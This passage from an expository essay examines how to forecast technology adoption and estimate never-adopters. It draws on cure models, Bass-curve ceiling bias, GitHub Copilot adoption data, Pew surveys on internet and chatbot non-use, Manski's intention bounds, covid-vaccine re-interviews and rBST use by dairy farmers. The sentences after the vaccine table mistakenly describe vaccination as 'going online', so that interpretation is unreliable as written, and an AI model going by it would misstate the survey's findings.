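With c at 0.5 and a hazard of 20%, the figures for the invented group B from the opening section, it falls quickly.

| Years on sale | Have adopted | Chance that a remaining non-adopter ever adopts | Share of remaining non-adopters who start in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 44% | 9% |
| 3 | 24% | 34% | 7% |
| 5 | 34% | 25% | 5% |
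| 10 | 45% | 10% | 2% |

After three years, a firm without the product is about twice as likely to be a refuser as a postponer. After ten years, nine in ten of the remaining firms are refusers. The last column falls because the keen firms adopt and leave the pool, even though no firm's attitude changes.

These odds are only as reliable as the estimates of c and h. Suppose a researcher follows 1,000 firms for three years and sees exactly what the split model predicts, with 100 adoptions in the first year, 80 in the second and 64 in the third. An ordinary hazard model, in which every firm eventually adopts and about 9% of the remaining firms do so each year, predicts 90, 82 and 74. The observed figures are about four times as probable under the split model, which is weak evidence for it. A 95% confidence range for the ceiling c would run from about 35% to 100%.

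With ten years of records, the same comparison favours the split model by a factor of more than 10^15. The number of firms is the same, but by then almost 90% of the eventual adopters have adopted and the curve has visibly flattened.

### How long is long enough?

Medical statisticians have studied this flattening most closely, because they want to know how many patients a treatment has cured. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace the idea to Boag, who in 1949 fitted a model in which some patients are permanently cured to records of 121 women with breast cancer. Their survival curve levels off with about 30% still alive (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%). It is flat from about 90 months after diagnosis, except for one death at 120 months. Maller and colleagues call a flat end to the curve suggestive but not definitive evidence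 of cures, because it can also arise by chance.

In the 1990s Maller and Zhou set out when the height of the flat part gives a trustworthy estimate. Follow-up must be "sufficient", meaning that the study runs longer than any susceptible patient could take to relapse. For adoption, the records would have to cover a longer period than the slowest eventual adopter takes to adopt. If they don't, the simplest estimate, which counts every firm that hasn't adopted by the end as a never-adopter, is too high. In the example above, 30% of firms have adopted after four years, so this estimate would be 70%, which is 20 points above the true share.

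No study can meet the strict condition if a few events could always come after it ends. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, propose a looser standard, in which follow-up is long enough if a susceptible person has less than a small chance, such as 1%, of having the event after the study ends. They test whether new events have become rare enough by the end of the study. They recommend starting by assuming that follow-up is too short, because wrongly concluding that it is long enough does more harm than the opposite mistake.

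Meeting the 1% standard takes 21 years if 20% of the remaining eventual adopters start each year, and nine years if 40% do. Meeting it in four years requires a rate of about 68%. The test also relies on new adoptions becoming steadily rarer towards the end, and a much better version of a chatbot could break that pattern by bringing in a new wave of users.

The length of follow-up needed can also differ between groups. Four years might be enough for programmers but far too short for nurses, so a single conclusion about the whole workforce could mislead. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) extends tests of whether follow-up is long enough to data sorted into categories.

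### Slow adopters who look like refusers

Even in long records, the hazard falls over time when some adopters are very slow, like half of group C in the opening section, just as it does when some people never adopt. A researcher who allows for never-adopters but not for differences in speed may then mistake slow adopters for never-adopters.

Jaggia used simulated data to measure how often this would mislead. He generated samples of 200 cases in which everyone would eventually have the event, but at speeds that differed for reasons hidden from the researcher. He ended observation when about 40% of the cases were still waiting, and repeated this 2,000 times. The split model's average estimate of the share of cases that would never have the event was 12% when the hidden differences were small and 17% when they were large. The true share was zero, but the average estimates looked statistically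 significant.

In the simulation with small hidden differences, the split model's hazard almost exactly matched the true one at time 10 (0.076 against 0.077), but by time 40 it was far too low (0.004 against 0.045). A forecaster using the split model would have concluded that adoption was over while people were still adopting at a steady rate.

The opposite error also occurs. When Jaggia generated data with 20% true never-cases and no hidden differences in speed, a model that allowed only for differences in speed estimated large ones and no never-cases. When he put both into the data, the split model overstated the never-share, at 26% to 29%. He advises allowing for both at once, which requires more data than allowing for either alone. He also warns that when the same traits appear in the "whether" and "when" equations, researchers can rarely use theory to decide which equation a trait belongs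 in.

### Ceilings fitted to early totals

Many forecasters have only yearly totals of users. The most common model for such data is the one the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. In this model, eventual adopters who have not yet adopted do so with hazard p + qF(t), where F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, p is the tendency to adopt regardless of others, and q is the strength of imitation. The forecaster estimates p and q together with the number of eventual adopters, m, which is the ceiling on adoption.

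Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined how estimates change as new years of data are added. Researchers had often found that the estimated ceiling lay close to the last observed total. Across twelve innovations, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% whenever the observed total grew by 10%. An estimate of a true ceiling should not keep rising with the data. Even in simulations where the model was exactly right and the true ceiling was known, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, the series was shorter or adoption was further from the ceiling. Making the model more flexible worsened the upward drift in the six cases where they tried it. Griliches's 53% ceiling for hybrid corn in Louisiana was also too low.

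A recent forecast for home solar panels shows the same pattern. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fits a logistic curve to installations from June 2016 onwards and finds a ceiling of 118,600, which is 6% above the last count of 112,086 in May 2024. The paper concludes that growth is quickly approaching saturation. It may be right, since the curve puts the fastest growth in early 2023. But judging by the 1997 study, we would expect this method to put the ceiling just above the last count wherever the series stopped.

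Early in a market, records of individual buyers predict later adoption better than totals do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass curve to an early-stage market, and its predictions of later adoption were off by 47% on average. A hazard model of individual households was off by 22%, and the paper's own model, in which households weigh buying now against buying later, was off by 16%.

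Even a flat stretch in total adoption may be a pause. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2005), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, model a market with two segments, one that follows new developments and one that mostly copies others. Adoption in the first segment can slow before the second gets going, which leaves a dip in the middle of the curve. Their model fitted 33 sets of sales and adoption data better than the standard Bass model did. A forecaster studying such a market during the dip might mistake the size of the first segment for the ceiling on adoption.

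Leaving non-adopters out of the data does even more harm. *Tricked by Truncation* (Van den Bulte and Iyengar, 2011) shows that the omission makes the hazard appear to rise over time, which researchers tend to interpret as people copying one another. Of the 1,000 firms above, 244 adopted within three years. In a sample of only those 244, the hazard appears to be 41% in the first year, 56% in the second and 100% in the third, because the sample contains no firm that took longer. The real hazard was 20% throughout. Van den Bulte and Iyengar tried four remedies, and only a likelihood corrected for the missing cases worked. A vendor's customer list has this defect, as does a survey that asks only chatbot users when they started.

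### Four years of AI records

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so the longest records of generative AI use cover about four years. Records for many professions and languages are shorter because a useful version came later. Formal models of how AI spreads are still rare, according to *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026).

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) has the best data on firms. It follows 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub, using GitHub's own records of which firms bought its AI coding assistant, Copilot. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) By mid-2025, two and a half years after the business version went on sale, 62% of the firms had adopted it.

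That total is consistent with very different futures. If every firm eventually adopts, a steady hazard of 3.3% a month gives 62% adoption by June 2025. If only 70% of firms ever adopt, a steady hazard of 7.2% a month among those firms gives the same figure. By June 2027, adoption reaches 83% in the first case and 69% in the second.

Monthly records could tell these two paths apart if the hazard were steady, but it was not. Large firms rarely let staff install software without approval from legal, security and purchasing teams, and these teams already met at fixed intervals to review the firm's GitHub contract. One year after its scheduled review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm whose review had not yet come. GitHub and its customers had set the dates before Copilot existed, so the gap has little to do with enthusiasm. Many of the firms without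 Copilot were waiting for their review, and a split model that ignored the review dates could easily count them as firms that would never adopt.

Not everyone in the remaining 38% has rejected AI coding tools. The business versions of two rival products, Claude Code and Cursor, came out in August and October 2025, after the data end.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, fitted an ordinary hazard model to when software engineers at Microsoft, where all three work, first opened Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. Copilot CLI is a version of the assistant that carries out tasks from the command line. They avoided the truncation problem because they had a list of every engineer who could have used it. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were more than three times as high if over a quarter of the people under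 the same manager's manager had recently used it than if none had. This may be partly because people under one senior manager often share projects and so do similar work.

They modelled trying the new tool separately from continuing to use it, and the two had different predictors. Engineers who had often used the older Copilot in their code editors had up to 83% higher odds of trying the new tool, but were slightly less likely to keep using it. The model doesn't include a share of engineers who never adopt, and sixteen weeks would be too short to estimate one.

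*Time-Varying Causal Survival Learning under Staggered Adoption* (2025) applies a related method to lawyers at a global firm. It tests whether lawyers who had started using the firm's own AI assistant became regular Microsoft Copilot users at a faster rate than those who had not. The ratio of the two rates can show that one group is quicker, but not what share of either group will ever become regular users.

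S-curves have fit data on total AI use poorly. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits a logistic curve to nine yearly figures for firms' use of AI of any kind, from 2017 to 2025, and finds that adoption did not follow a clean S. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) reports 18 months of weekly use of a document tool among 1,200 employees of a large company. Use dipped at times, which logistic and Bass curves can't reproduce because they only rise. The tool also changed twice, from a separate chat window to a built-in feature and then to one that carried out tasks by itself. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that each new wave of AI abilities raises the ceiling, so any single logistic curve will put it too low. Its alternative adds up three waves, but the author set their sizes by calibration, so it gives no evidence of how high the ceiling is.

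None of the studies that follow individual firms or workers estimates a never-adopter share for AI. For most groups, an estimate made now would be of little use, because few groups start using AI at anything close to 68% a year. Four years of data can set a lower bound on the share that will ever adopt. If adopting means ever having started, that bound is the share that has already adopted. The upper bound stays near 100% until new adoptions nearly stop.

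A forecaster who still wants to use a fitted ceiling can easily test it by refitting the model without the last year of data. If the ceiling fitted to data up to 2025 is just above the 2025 total, and the ceiling fitted to data up to 2026 is just above the 2026 total, the estimate is rising with the data and should carry little weight in a forecast for 2035.

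## People who said they would stay offline, and people who say they will not use chatbots

A forecaster who cannot wait for adoption to level off can ask non-users what they plan to do. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people without internet access this question in April 2000, and its later surveys can be used to check the answers.

*Who's Not Online* (Lenhart, 2000) reports a Pew survey of 2,503 adults, 1,158 of whom had no internet access. Of those without access, 32% said they definitely would not get it, 25% said they probably would not, 29% said they probably would, and 12% said they definitely would. About half of American adults, some 94 million people, were offline, so the 57% who said they definitely or probably would not get access represented roughly 54 million people. Lenhart concluded that the internet's rapid growth would slow.

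When Pew asked again in 2002, 56% of non-users thought they would probably or definitely never go online. Internet use had stayed between 57% and 61% since October 2001. Pew Research Center's *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* (2003) suggested that people dropping offline might be cancelling out the newcomers, that a weak economy might be to blame, or that adoption might have peaked. But use went on to reach 76% in 2010 and 97% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026).

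Lenhart's other forecast was much more accurate. Most offline people under 30 planned to get access, so Lenhart expected internet use to match the telephone's 94% "perhaps in a generation". Internet use was 93% in 2021 and 95% in 2023.

### How many refusers went online after all

The rise to 97% does not by itself prove that anyone who said no in 2000 later went online. *Who's Not Online* reports that 81% of the people who said "definitely not" were over 50, as were 64% of those who said "probably not". Many of them have since died, and younger people who grew up with the internet have taken their place in the surveys.

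The refusers aged 50 or under, about 14 million people or roughly 11% of American adults in that age range, are a better test. The survivors were in their mid-forties to mid-seventies in 2026, when Pew found 1% of people aged 30 to 49 offline, 2% of those aged 50 to 64 and 11% of those 65 and over. Weighting these figures by how many of the group's years of age fall in each bracket gives an offline share of about 5%. That is probably too high, since the 11% includes people in their eighties and nineties.

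Even if every one of those offline people had been a refuser in 2000, refusers making up about 6 of the original 11 percentage points must still have gone online, which is just over half of the refusers who are alive. Comparing shares of the living accounts for deaths, as long as refusers died at about the same rate as other people their age. If they died faster, the fraction is a little lower. If a sixth of the 14 million have died, about six million people went online after telling Pew, in effect, that they would not.

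This minimum depends on how Pew conducted its surveys. Pew moved from telephone to web and postal surveys in 2023, and measured internet use among people 65 and over rose from 75% in 2021 to 88%. Using the 2021 figures instead gives a minimum of about a third.

It also took a long time to become visible. In 2010 about 18% of the same age group was still offline, more than the 11% who had refused, so ten years of Pew's totals were compatible with every younger refuser having stayed offline. The offline share first fell below 11% in 2016.

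People who said they would stay offline but later went online did not necessarily change their basic attitude. In March 2000 only 1% of American adults had broadband at home, so most non-users were turning down a slow dial-up connection on a desktop computer. Someone who disliked dial-up and bought a smartphone in 2014 might still dislike dial-up. By the definitions used here, many of these "refusers" were postponers who could not foresee the technology they would later adopt.

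### Why the people left behind sound more determined

As with the invented firms in the previous section, the keenest non-users adopt first and drop out of later surveys of non-users, so the results change even if nobody changes their mind. If 100 non-users include 40 refusers and 60 postponers, and half of the postponers adopt, 70 non-users remain and the refusers' share rises from 40% to 57%. A newspaper could then truthfully report that resistance among non-users was growing, although the number of refusers had not changed.

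In Pew Research Center's 2013 survey, 92% of offline adults said they were not interested in using the internet or email, and only 8% said they would like to start. The increase from the 57% who said no in 2000 doesn't necessarily mean that attitudes hardened, because the 2000 question was about what people expected to do and the 2013 question was about what they wanted.

Pew Research Center had also asked non-users in 2000 and 2002 whether they wanted to go online, a question closer to the 2013 one. The last column below shows the offline adults who did not say they wanted to go online, as a share of all adults.

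| Year | Adults offline | Offline adults who wanted to go online | Offline and not wanting to, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 48% | 16% | 40% |
| 2002 | 42% | 14% | 36% |
| 2013 | 15% | 8% | 14% |

Uninterested people rose from 84% to 92% of non-users, but their share of all adults fell by about two-thirds. Their share of non-users rose because of a selection effect. People who wanted to go online left the offline group faster, falling from nearly 8% of adults to about 1%. Uninterested people were leaving it too, some by dying and some by going online. In 2013, 17% of Americans aged 50 to 64 were offline. By 2026, when those people were 63 to 77, only 11% of everyone over 65 was offline.

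The older surveys also give reason to be careful with the word "interested". In April 2000, 16% of non-users wanted to go online but 41% expected to, so at least a quarter expected to go online without saying they wanted to. In 2013, only 21% of offline adults said they were "just not interested", according to Nagel's *Who Doesn't Use the Internet*. Others said they had no computer (13%), found the internet too difficult or frustrating (10%) or thought they were too old to learn (8%).

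A forecaster can avoid the selection effect by dividing the number of refusers by the size of the whole group, including users. A falling share then means refusers are adopting, dying or changing their answers, while a rising share is evidence of hardening.

### Chatbots in February 2026

Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults about chatbots in February 2026, and the results look much like those for internet use in 2000. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of respondents, and a majority of those over 50, said they never use one. Asked how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, 67% of the non-users said not too likely or not at all likely, including 40% who said not at all likely. Another 16% said somewhat likely, 5% said very or extremely likely, and 12% were not sure.

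Pew also asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45%, and not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%. Only 3% gave fear of other people's judgment as a major reason. In 2000, 51% of people without internet access thought they were missing nothing, 54% thought the internet was dangerous, and 36% thought it was confusing.

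Pew's list of reasons makes it hard to tell postponers from refusers. It left out lack of time and lack of money, which were signs of postponing in the German study by Heidenreich and colleagues, and distrust of chatbots' answers fits both groups. Lack of interest seems closest to being content with things as they are, which pointed towards refusal in that study, but it can also mean that a person does not know what the tool is for.

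*Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) gives some support to that reading. The researchers interviewed 23 people who had rarely or never used chatbots. They had concluded from their pilots that non-adopters find it very hard to imagine uses for a chatbot, so they showed recordings of ChatGPT writing school absence notes or a grocery list that respected food restrictions. In 2003, Pew similarly linked people's indifference about the internet to misconceptions about what the web and email offered.

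In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) divided 373 non-users into 151 who did not know about chatbots or could not use them and 222 who had chosen not to. Of the 222, 32% said they had no interest at all in future use. That is about a fifth of all the non-users, far fewer than the 60% who had chosen not to use chatbots.

### Where the comparison with the internet breaks down

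A larger share of non-users said no to chatbots (67%) than to the internet (57%), but Pew asked the chatbot non-users about the next year and the internet non-users about any time in the future. Someone who plans to try a chatbot when they retire in 2028 should answer "not at all likely". The 67% therefore includes people who plan to start later as well as people who refuse, so it is not an estimate of the share who will never adopt.

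Cost kept many willing people offline in 2000. Getting online meant buying a computer and paying for a connection, and 38% of American adults did not use a computer at all. Of those offline, 39% thought the internet too expensive. Many of them went online when prices fell. People can try a chatbot for free on a phone they already own. Few people in 2026 are waiting for the price to fall, so a larger proportion of the remaining non-users are probably unwilling than in 2000. However, someone who changes their mind about chatbots can start using one within a minute, which no offline household could do in 2000.

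Users are also harder to tell from non-users with AI than they were with the internet. Pew asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and someone who reads the AI-written summary above a page of search results can honestly answer "never". The polling firm Gallup asks separately about generative AI, voice assistants, personalised recommendations and smart devices such as robot vacuum cleaners, which many people use without thinking of them as AI. The internet had a milder version of this problem. In 2002 a fifth of non-users lived with someone who went online at home, and some had that person send their email. Today software companies put AI in front of people who never asked for it. A forecast that people will refuse chatbots could therefore prove right even if most of those people read AI-written text every day.

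The answers from February 2026 also don't imply that growth is about to stop. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 23% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), though Pew changed its question in the last year. If chatbot use as a whole rises by another 10 points and nobody stops, one non-user in five has to start, which is almost the same as the 21% who called starting at least somewhat likely. The change at work has been even faster. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use AI in their workplace fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% in November.

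The selection effect will also affect the next survey. In this one, 67% of non-users said they were unlikely to start using chatbots. If half of the other 33% have started by February 2027, and nobody else has, that share will rise to 80% even if no remaining non-user changes their answer. Reporters could easily mistake the rise for growing opposition.

### What an honest "no" can predict

People who say they will not do something and later do it may not have misjudged themselves. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989; journal version 1990), the economist Charles Manski asked how much a yes-or-no question can reveal when people predict their own behavior as well as possible. He assumed that each respondent knows the true probability of doing what the question describes, and answers "yes" if it is above one half and "no" if it is below.

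Suppose every non-user has a 49% chance of starting within the year. All of them should answer "no", and 49% of them will start. Nobody has lied or misjudged anything. The answer "no" covers every probability from 0 to one half, and "yes" covers every probability from one half to 1. So among people who say no, the share who go on to adopt can be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and among those who say yes it can be anywhere from 50% to 100%. If q is the share of the group that says yes, then

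q/2 ≤ share who adopt ≤ q/2 + 1/2

The range is always 50 percentage points wide, however many people the pollster interviews.

If Pew's chatbot non-users who answered "somewhat likely" or better (21%) have at least an even chance of starting within the year, those who answered "unlikely" (67%) have at most an even chance, and the unsure 12% could do anything, then between 10.5% and 66.5% of non-users should start. Chatbot use in February 2027 would be between 54% and 83%, if no current user stops. Even the lower figure may be too high, because many people probably say "somewhat likely" when they mean less than an even chance.

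Manski's limits on the group's behaviour also assume that the surprises affecting people are mostly separate, such as a new job for one person and an illness for another. The limits can fail when a single surprise affects everyone, which he calls an aggregate shock. If every non-user has a 30% chance of starting, but only because there is a 30% chance that someone will release a chatbot they all want, then either all of them start or none do. The assumption is harder to meet for AI because a much better model, or an assistant switched on by default in a popular phone, is this kind of shock.

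Real respondents do not always predict their own behavior as well as Manski's ideal ones. He checked the limits against an autumn 1973 survey that asked members of the American high-school class of 1972 what they expected to be doing a year later. Of the men who expected to be working, 80% were, as were 42% of the men who did not expect to be. Both figures fit the limits. But only 16% of the men who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses were taking them, and the limits required at least half.

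A survey of married life and fertility gives a result closer to Pew's one-year question. Of the women who said in 1970 that they intended to have more children, 66% had done so by 1975, against 12% of those who said they did not. The women were better at predicting whether they would have another child than when. Among those who intended to have one, only 41% of those who meant to have it within two years did so, and 29% of those who did not mean to have it so soon had one in that time. If non-users of chatbots are similar, a question about the next 12 months asks them for the kind of prediction they are worse at making.

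Manski proposed asking non-users for a probability, such as 10% or 40%. If they know their own chances, the average of their answers estimates the share who will adopt, and the 50-point range disappears. Pew's scale from "not at all" to "extremely" likely records degrees of likelihood, but nobody knows what number a given respondent has in mind. *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures* (Bemmaor, 1995) presents a model that converts stated buying intentions into purchase probabilities and sets limits on the share of people who go on to buy. In several datasets, the actual share of buyers fell within those limits.

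### Asking the same people again

To learn how well a "no" predicts what people later do, researchers have to go back to the people who said it. KFF, an American health research organisation, did this for the covid vaccine. It surveyed a national sample of adults in mid-January 2021, when supplies were short, and invited the same people back in mid-June to compare their plans with what they reported having done (KFF, 2021).

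| Answer in January 2021 | Had at least one dose by June |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | 92% |
| Wait and see | 54% |
| Only if required, or definitely not | 24% |

The answers were useful for ranking people by how likely they were to go online, but they were often wrong about individuals. Nearly half of those who were waiting had not gone online, and a quarter of the refusers had. Some of those refusers named a husband, a friend or an employer as the reason. One woman in Indiana who had answered "definitely not" said her husband had pestered her until she gave in.

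Ordinary surveys over the same months missed nearly all of this movement. In both January and May, KFF found that 7% of adults would have the vaccine only if required and 13% definitely would not, so to a forecaster the refusing group would have looked like a fixed fifth of the population. The re-interviews imply that about 5% of all adults had left this group by having the vaccine, while 6% had entered it after saying in January that they would have the vaccine as soon as possible or wait and see. These flows almost cancelled out. Many of the people moving towards refusal gave side effects as the reason, sometimes after watching a relative fall ill.

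The selection effect appears in the same data. People who had refused in January made up a little over a fifth of the unvaccinated at that time. By June they made up nearly half of those still unvaccinated, even though a quarter of the January refusers had since had the vaccine.

KFF's figures do not transfer directly to AI. The vaccine was free, took one or two visits and came with strong pressure from governments, doctors and families, while using a chatbot is a habit that people can drop. KFF also combined "only if required" with "definitely not", although someone who gave the first answer and then got vaccinated because an employer demanded it did what they had said they would. An AI survey should keep the two answers separate, because many employees may answer "only if required".

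Researchers have begun to survey the same people twice about AI, but not in a way that would settle whether people who say they will not use chatbots later do. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a panel of 12,224 Americans in two waves a year apart. They focus on differences in use between groups, many of which seemed to be widening, rather than on whether people who had ruled out chatbots later used one. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) compared the stated intentions of state transport department employees before and after an eight-week trial of Copilot. It had no usage logs to check those intentions against, and its proposed next steps include linking the surveys to such logs and running a third survey after six or twelve months.

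Pew is well placed to do better, because everyone it asked about chatbots in February 2026 belongs to its standing panel, so it can ask the same people again. About 1,000 of them were non-users who called it "not at all likely" that they would start within the year. If most answer again in February 2027 and 10% have started, the margin of error on that figure will be roughly two points either way. Pew would then know how far to trust a "not at all likely" answer over one year. It would need several more rounds to learn how many of those people still give that answer in 2035.

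## Dairy farmers and a milk hormone: trial, then abandonment

Agricultural economists in California asked dairy farmers every year from 1987 to 1993 whether they would use a milk hormone that was not yet on sale. After its launch, they went back to the farmers to find out who had tried it and who had stopped. Pew has not yet gone back to the people who ruled out chatbots in February 2026.

The product was recombinant bovine somatotropin (rBST), a copy of a natural cow growth hormone that increases milk production when injected. The natural hormone was impractical for farmers to use because one cow's daily dose took the pituitary glands of 25 others. In the late 1970s Dale Bauman, an animal scientist at Cornell University, put the cow's gene for the hormone into a bacterium, which made large-scale production cheap. The US Food and Drug Administration approved rBST in November 1993, and the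 chemical company Monsanto began selling it as Posilac in February 1994.

Economists had been forecasting the hormone's spread for years. Butler and Henriques (2001), in *Adoption and Diffusion of Biotechnology*, report that earlier studies expected between 33% and 92% of farmers to adopt it eventually. Some of the high figures rested on weak evidence, as two early surveys had response rates of 13% and 32% and began by telling farmers that milk production could rise by up to 40%. Opponents also had reason to believe the high forecasts, since they feared that a surplus of cheap milk would ruin small farms. *rBST Adoption in the United States* (Barham and Foltz, 2002) reports that both sides expected a "juggernaut".

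### Seven years of answers about a product nobody could buy

The California survey began with 152 producers, about 7% of the state's total, and grew to about 10% of producers in 1990. Each year the researchers asked farmers whether they would use rBST immediately, wait, or not use it at all.

| Answer | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would use it immediately | 9% | 4% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
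| Would wait | 34% | 51% | 45% | 27% | 26% |
| Would not use it | 29% | 27% | 45% | 57% | 62% |
| Uncertain | 29% | 18% | 8% | 9% | 8% |

Refusals more than doubled in six years. The selection effect that inflated refusal among people without internet access can't explain this, because no farmer could leave the pool by adopting. Many farmers made up their minds. The uncertain group shrank by 21 percentage points and the prospective users by 12, which together account for the 33-point rise in refusals. The larger sample may have raised the 1990 figure somewhat, but refusals had already reached 45% the year before.

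Butler's *rBST*, which covers the same survey, reports that farmers worried mainly that consumers would object, that extra milk would push prices down and that the cows would "burn out". The worry about consumers grew most over the years, and many farmers considered it the main reason for the industry's doubts.

Then the product went on sale.

| Group | 1994 | 1997/98 |
|---|---|---|
| Using rBST | 18% | 28% |
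| Used it and stopped | 5% | 18% |
| Not used, but considering it | 18% | 9% |
| Not used and not considering it | 59% | 46% |

In 1993, only 4% of farmers said they would use rBST immediately, yet 23% had tried it within nine months of its release. Many farmers must have waited only a few months, or said no when they meant "not yet". In 1993, 38% had not ruled rBST out, and by 1997/98 about 46% had used it at some point, so at least 8% of all farmers, or one in eight of those who had refused, tried it after saying no. The comparison is rough because the 1997/98 survey included many farms outside the original sample.

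Between the two surveys, the share of farmers using the hormone rose by less than 10 percentage points, while the share who had ever tried it doubled and the share who had given it up more than tripled.

### Why a sensible farmer might wait

A farmer who expects a new tool to be profitable may still do better by waiting. Suppose a tool costs 100 to set up and has an even chance of suiting the farm. If it does, it yields 30 a year forever, starting a year after purchase. If it doesn't, it yields nothing. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the 30 a year is worth 300 today.

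Adopt now: 0.5 × 300 − 100 = 50

Wait a year, then decide: 0.5 × (300 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 91

The farmer who waits learns during the year whether the tool works, perhaps from a neighbour or a university trial, and buys it only if it does. Adopting now is a good investment, but waiting is worth almost twice as much because it removes the risk of spending 100 on something useless. Someone who sees this farmer turn down a profitable tool could easily mistake a sensible delay for hostility to the tool.

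If the tool costs 10, the answer changes:

Adopt now: 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140

Wait a year, then decide: 0.5 × (300 − 10) / 1.1 ≈ 132

A farmer who waits loses the first year's yield, worth about 14 on average, but saves about 55% of the set-up cost. These amounts are equal when the set-up cost is 25, so below that a farmer has no reason to wait for information.

rBST was closer to the cheap tool. BioWorld reported a regular price of $6.60 per dose at its launch, with one dose every 14 days, or about 50 cents per cow per day. A farmer could treat a few cows, look at the milk and stop. With a cheap tool, people do their learning after they adopt, and some of them learn that it isn't for them. In the example, half of those who buy the tool for 10 will abandon it, and none of them made a mistake in trying it. We should therefore expect many dropouts from a cheap product of uncertain value, and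 many people holding back from an expensive one.

AI tools can be easy or expensive to adopt. An individual can try a free chatbot in little more than an hour, so someone who still hasn't opened one after four years is probably not waiting for evidence that it works, though they may be short of time or unaware of it. A hospital that would have to retrain its staff and satisfy its lawyers faces something more like the cost of 100, so its delay is weaker evidence of rejection.

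One problem with the example is that some farmer has to try the tool first. If they all wait for a neighbour to do it, nobody learns anything in the first year, and they are in the same position in the second.

### A forecast that agreed with another forecast

The California researchers included this choice between adopting and waiting in their forecast. They fitted a model to the answers from 1987 to 1990 and predicted that 63% of farmers would adopt, or 53% if the model did not allow for some farmers not yet knowing enough to decide. The model also implied that large farms would adopt sooner, since they could spread the cost of learning about the hormone over more cows.

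Butler and Henriques later tested the forecast against the 1997/98 survey, arrived at 58.6%, and judged their ability to project adoption "fairly accurate". But that figure is another prediction, not the share of farmers who adopted rBST.

The study used 473 farms with complete records to devise a rule that sorted farms into users and non-users by six traits: herd size, milk per cow, the farmer's years of experience, education, computer use, and use of feed buffers (additives that keep a cow's digestion stable on rich feed). A "user" was anyone who had ever used rBST, including those who had stopped. The rule classified 277 farms (58.6%) as users, but the actual number was 228 (48%). It wrongly counted 91 non-users as users and missed 42 users.

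The 63% forecast was therefore 15 points too high, even counting every farmer who had ever given a cow one injection as an adopter. It was more than double the 28% who were using rBST at the time of the survey. The researchers interpreted the 91 misclassified farms as likely future adopters and projected that 82% of past and current users would continue, even though about 39% of the farmers who had tried the hormone had already stopped.

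A simpler forecast, counting all the farmers who said they would use rBST either immediately or after waiting, did better. In 1993 it gave 30%, close to the 28% who were using rBST four or five years later. Some of this accuracy was luck, because the same question would have given 55% in 1988.

The early model was much better at describing which farms would adopt than how many would. In both analyses, farmers with large, productive herds were more likely to use rBST, as were better-educated farmers with computers. A forecaster can therefore know who is most likely to adopt without knowing where adoption will stop. Schmidt and Witte's model of former prisoners, by contrast, estimated the overall share well but often misjudged individuals.

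### Counting the farmers who gave it up

By 2001, about 35% of American dairy cows were in herds where the farmer used rBST. Only about 15% of farms used it, according to Barham and Foltz, because the users had large herds. They typically treated half their cows, so about 17% of the country's dairy cows received the hormone. Even if it raised those cows' yield by 20%, it added only 3.5% to the national milk supply, about as much as breeding and better management add in two years. A forecast of "35% adoption" would have been right for the share of cows in these herds but badly wrong for the share of farms.

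In the states with data, between 25% and 40% of the farmers who had tried rBST no longer used it. In *rBST Use Among U.S. Dairy Farmers*, Barham, Foltz and colleagues (2002) compared these dropouts with continuing users and with farmers who had never tried it. In Minnesota and Wisconsin, the dropouts had 85 cows on average, the users 91 and the never-triers 54. The dropouts also had larger herds than the never-triers in the other regions, and a statistical comparison could not reliably distinguish the dropouts from the users.

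That study had only 89 dropouts, too few to rule out real differences. *The Adoption and Disadoption of Recombinant Bovine Somatotropin in the U.S. Dairy Industry* (An, 2008) used a 2005 national survey of 1,426 conventional dairy farms. About 17% were using rBST, and 29% of those who had ever used it had stopped. On most measures, the dropouts fell between current users and farms that had never used it. They averaged 228 cows, against 328 for users, and 67% kept records on individual cows, against 90%. Their milk production per cow was much closer to that of farms that had never used rBST.

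Dropouts and never-triers are different groups. In California in 1997/98, a quarter of the farms not using rBST had already tried it. These were the non-users most like the users, and they had rejected the product after using it, so a forecaster would have been wrong to treat them as potential customers who hadn't got round to it yet. Interviews with Wisconsin farmers suggested that few who had quit wanted to go back.

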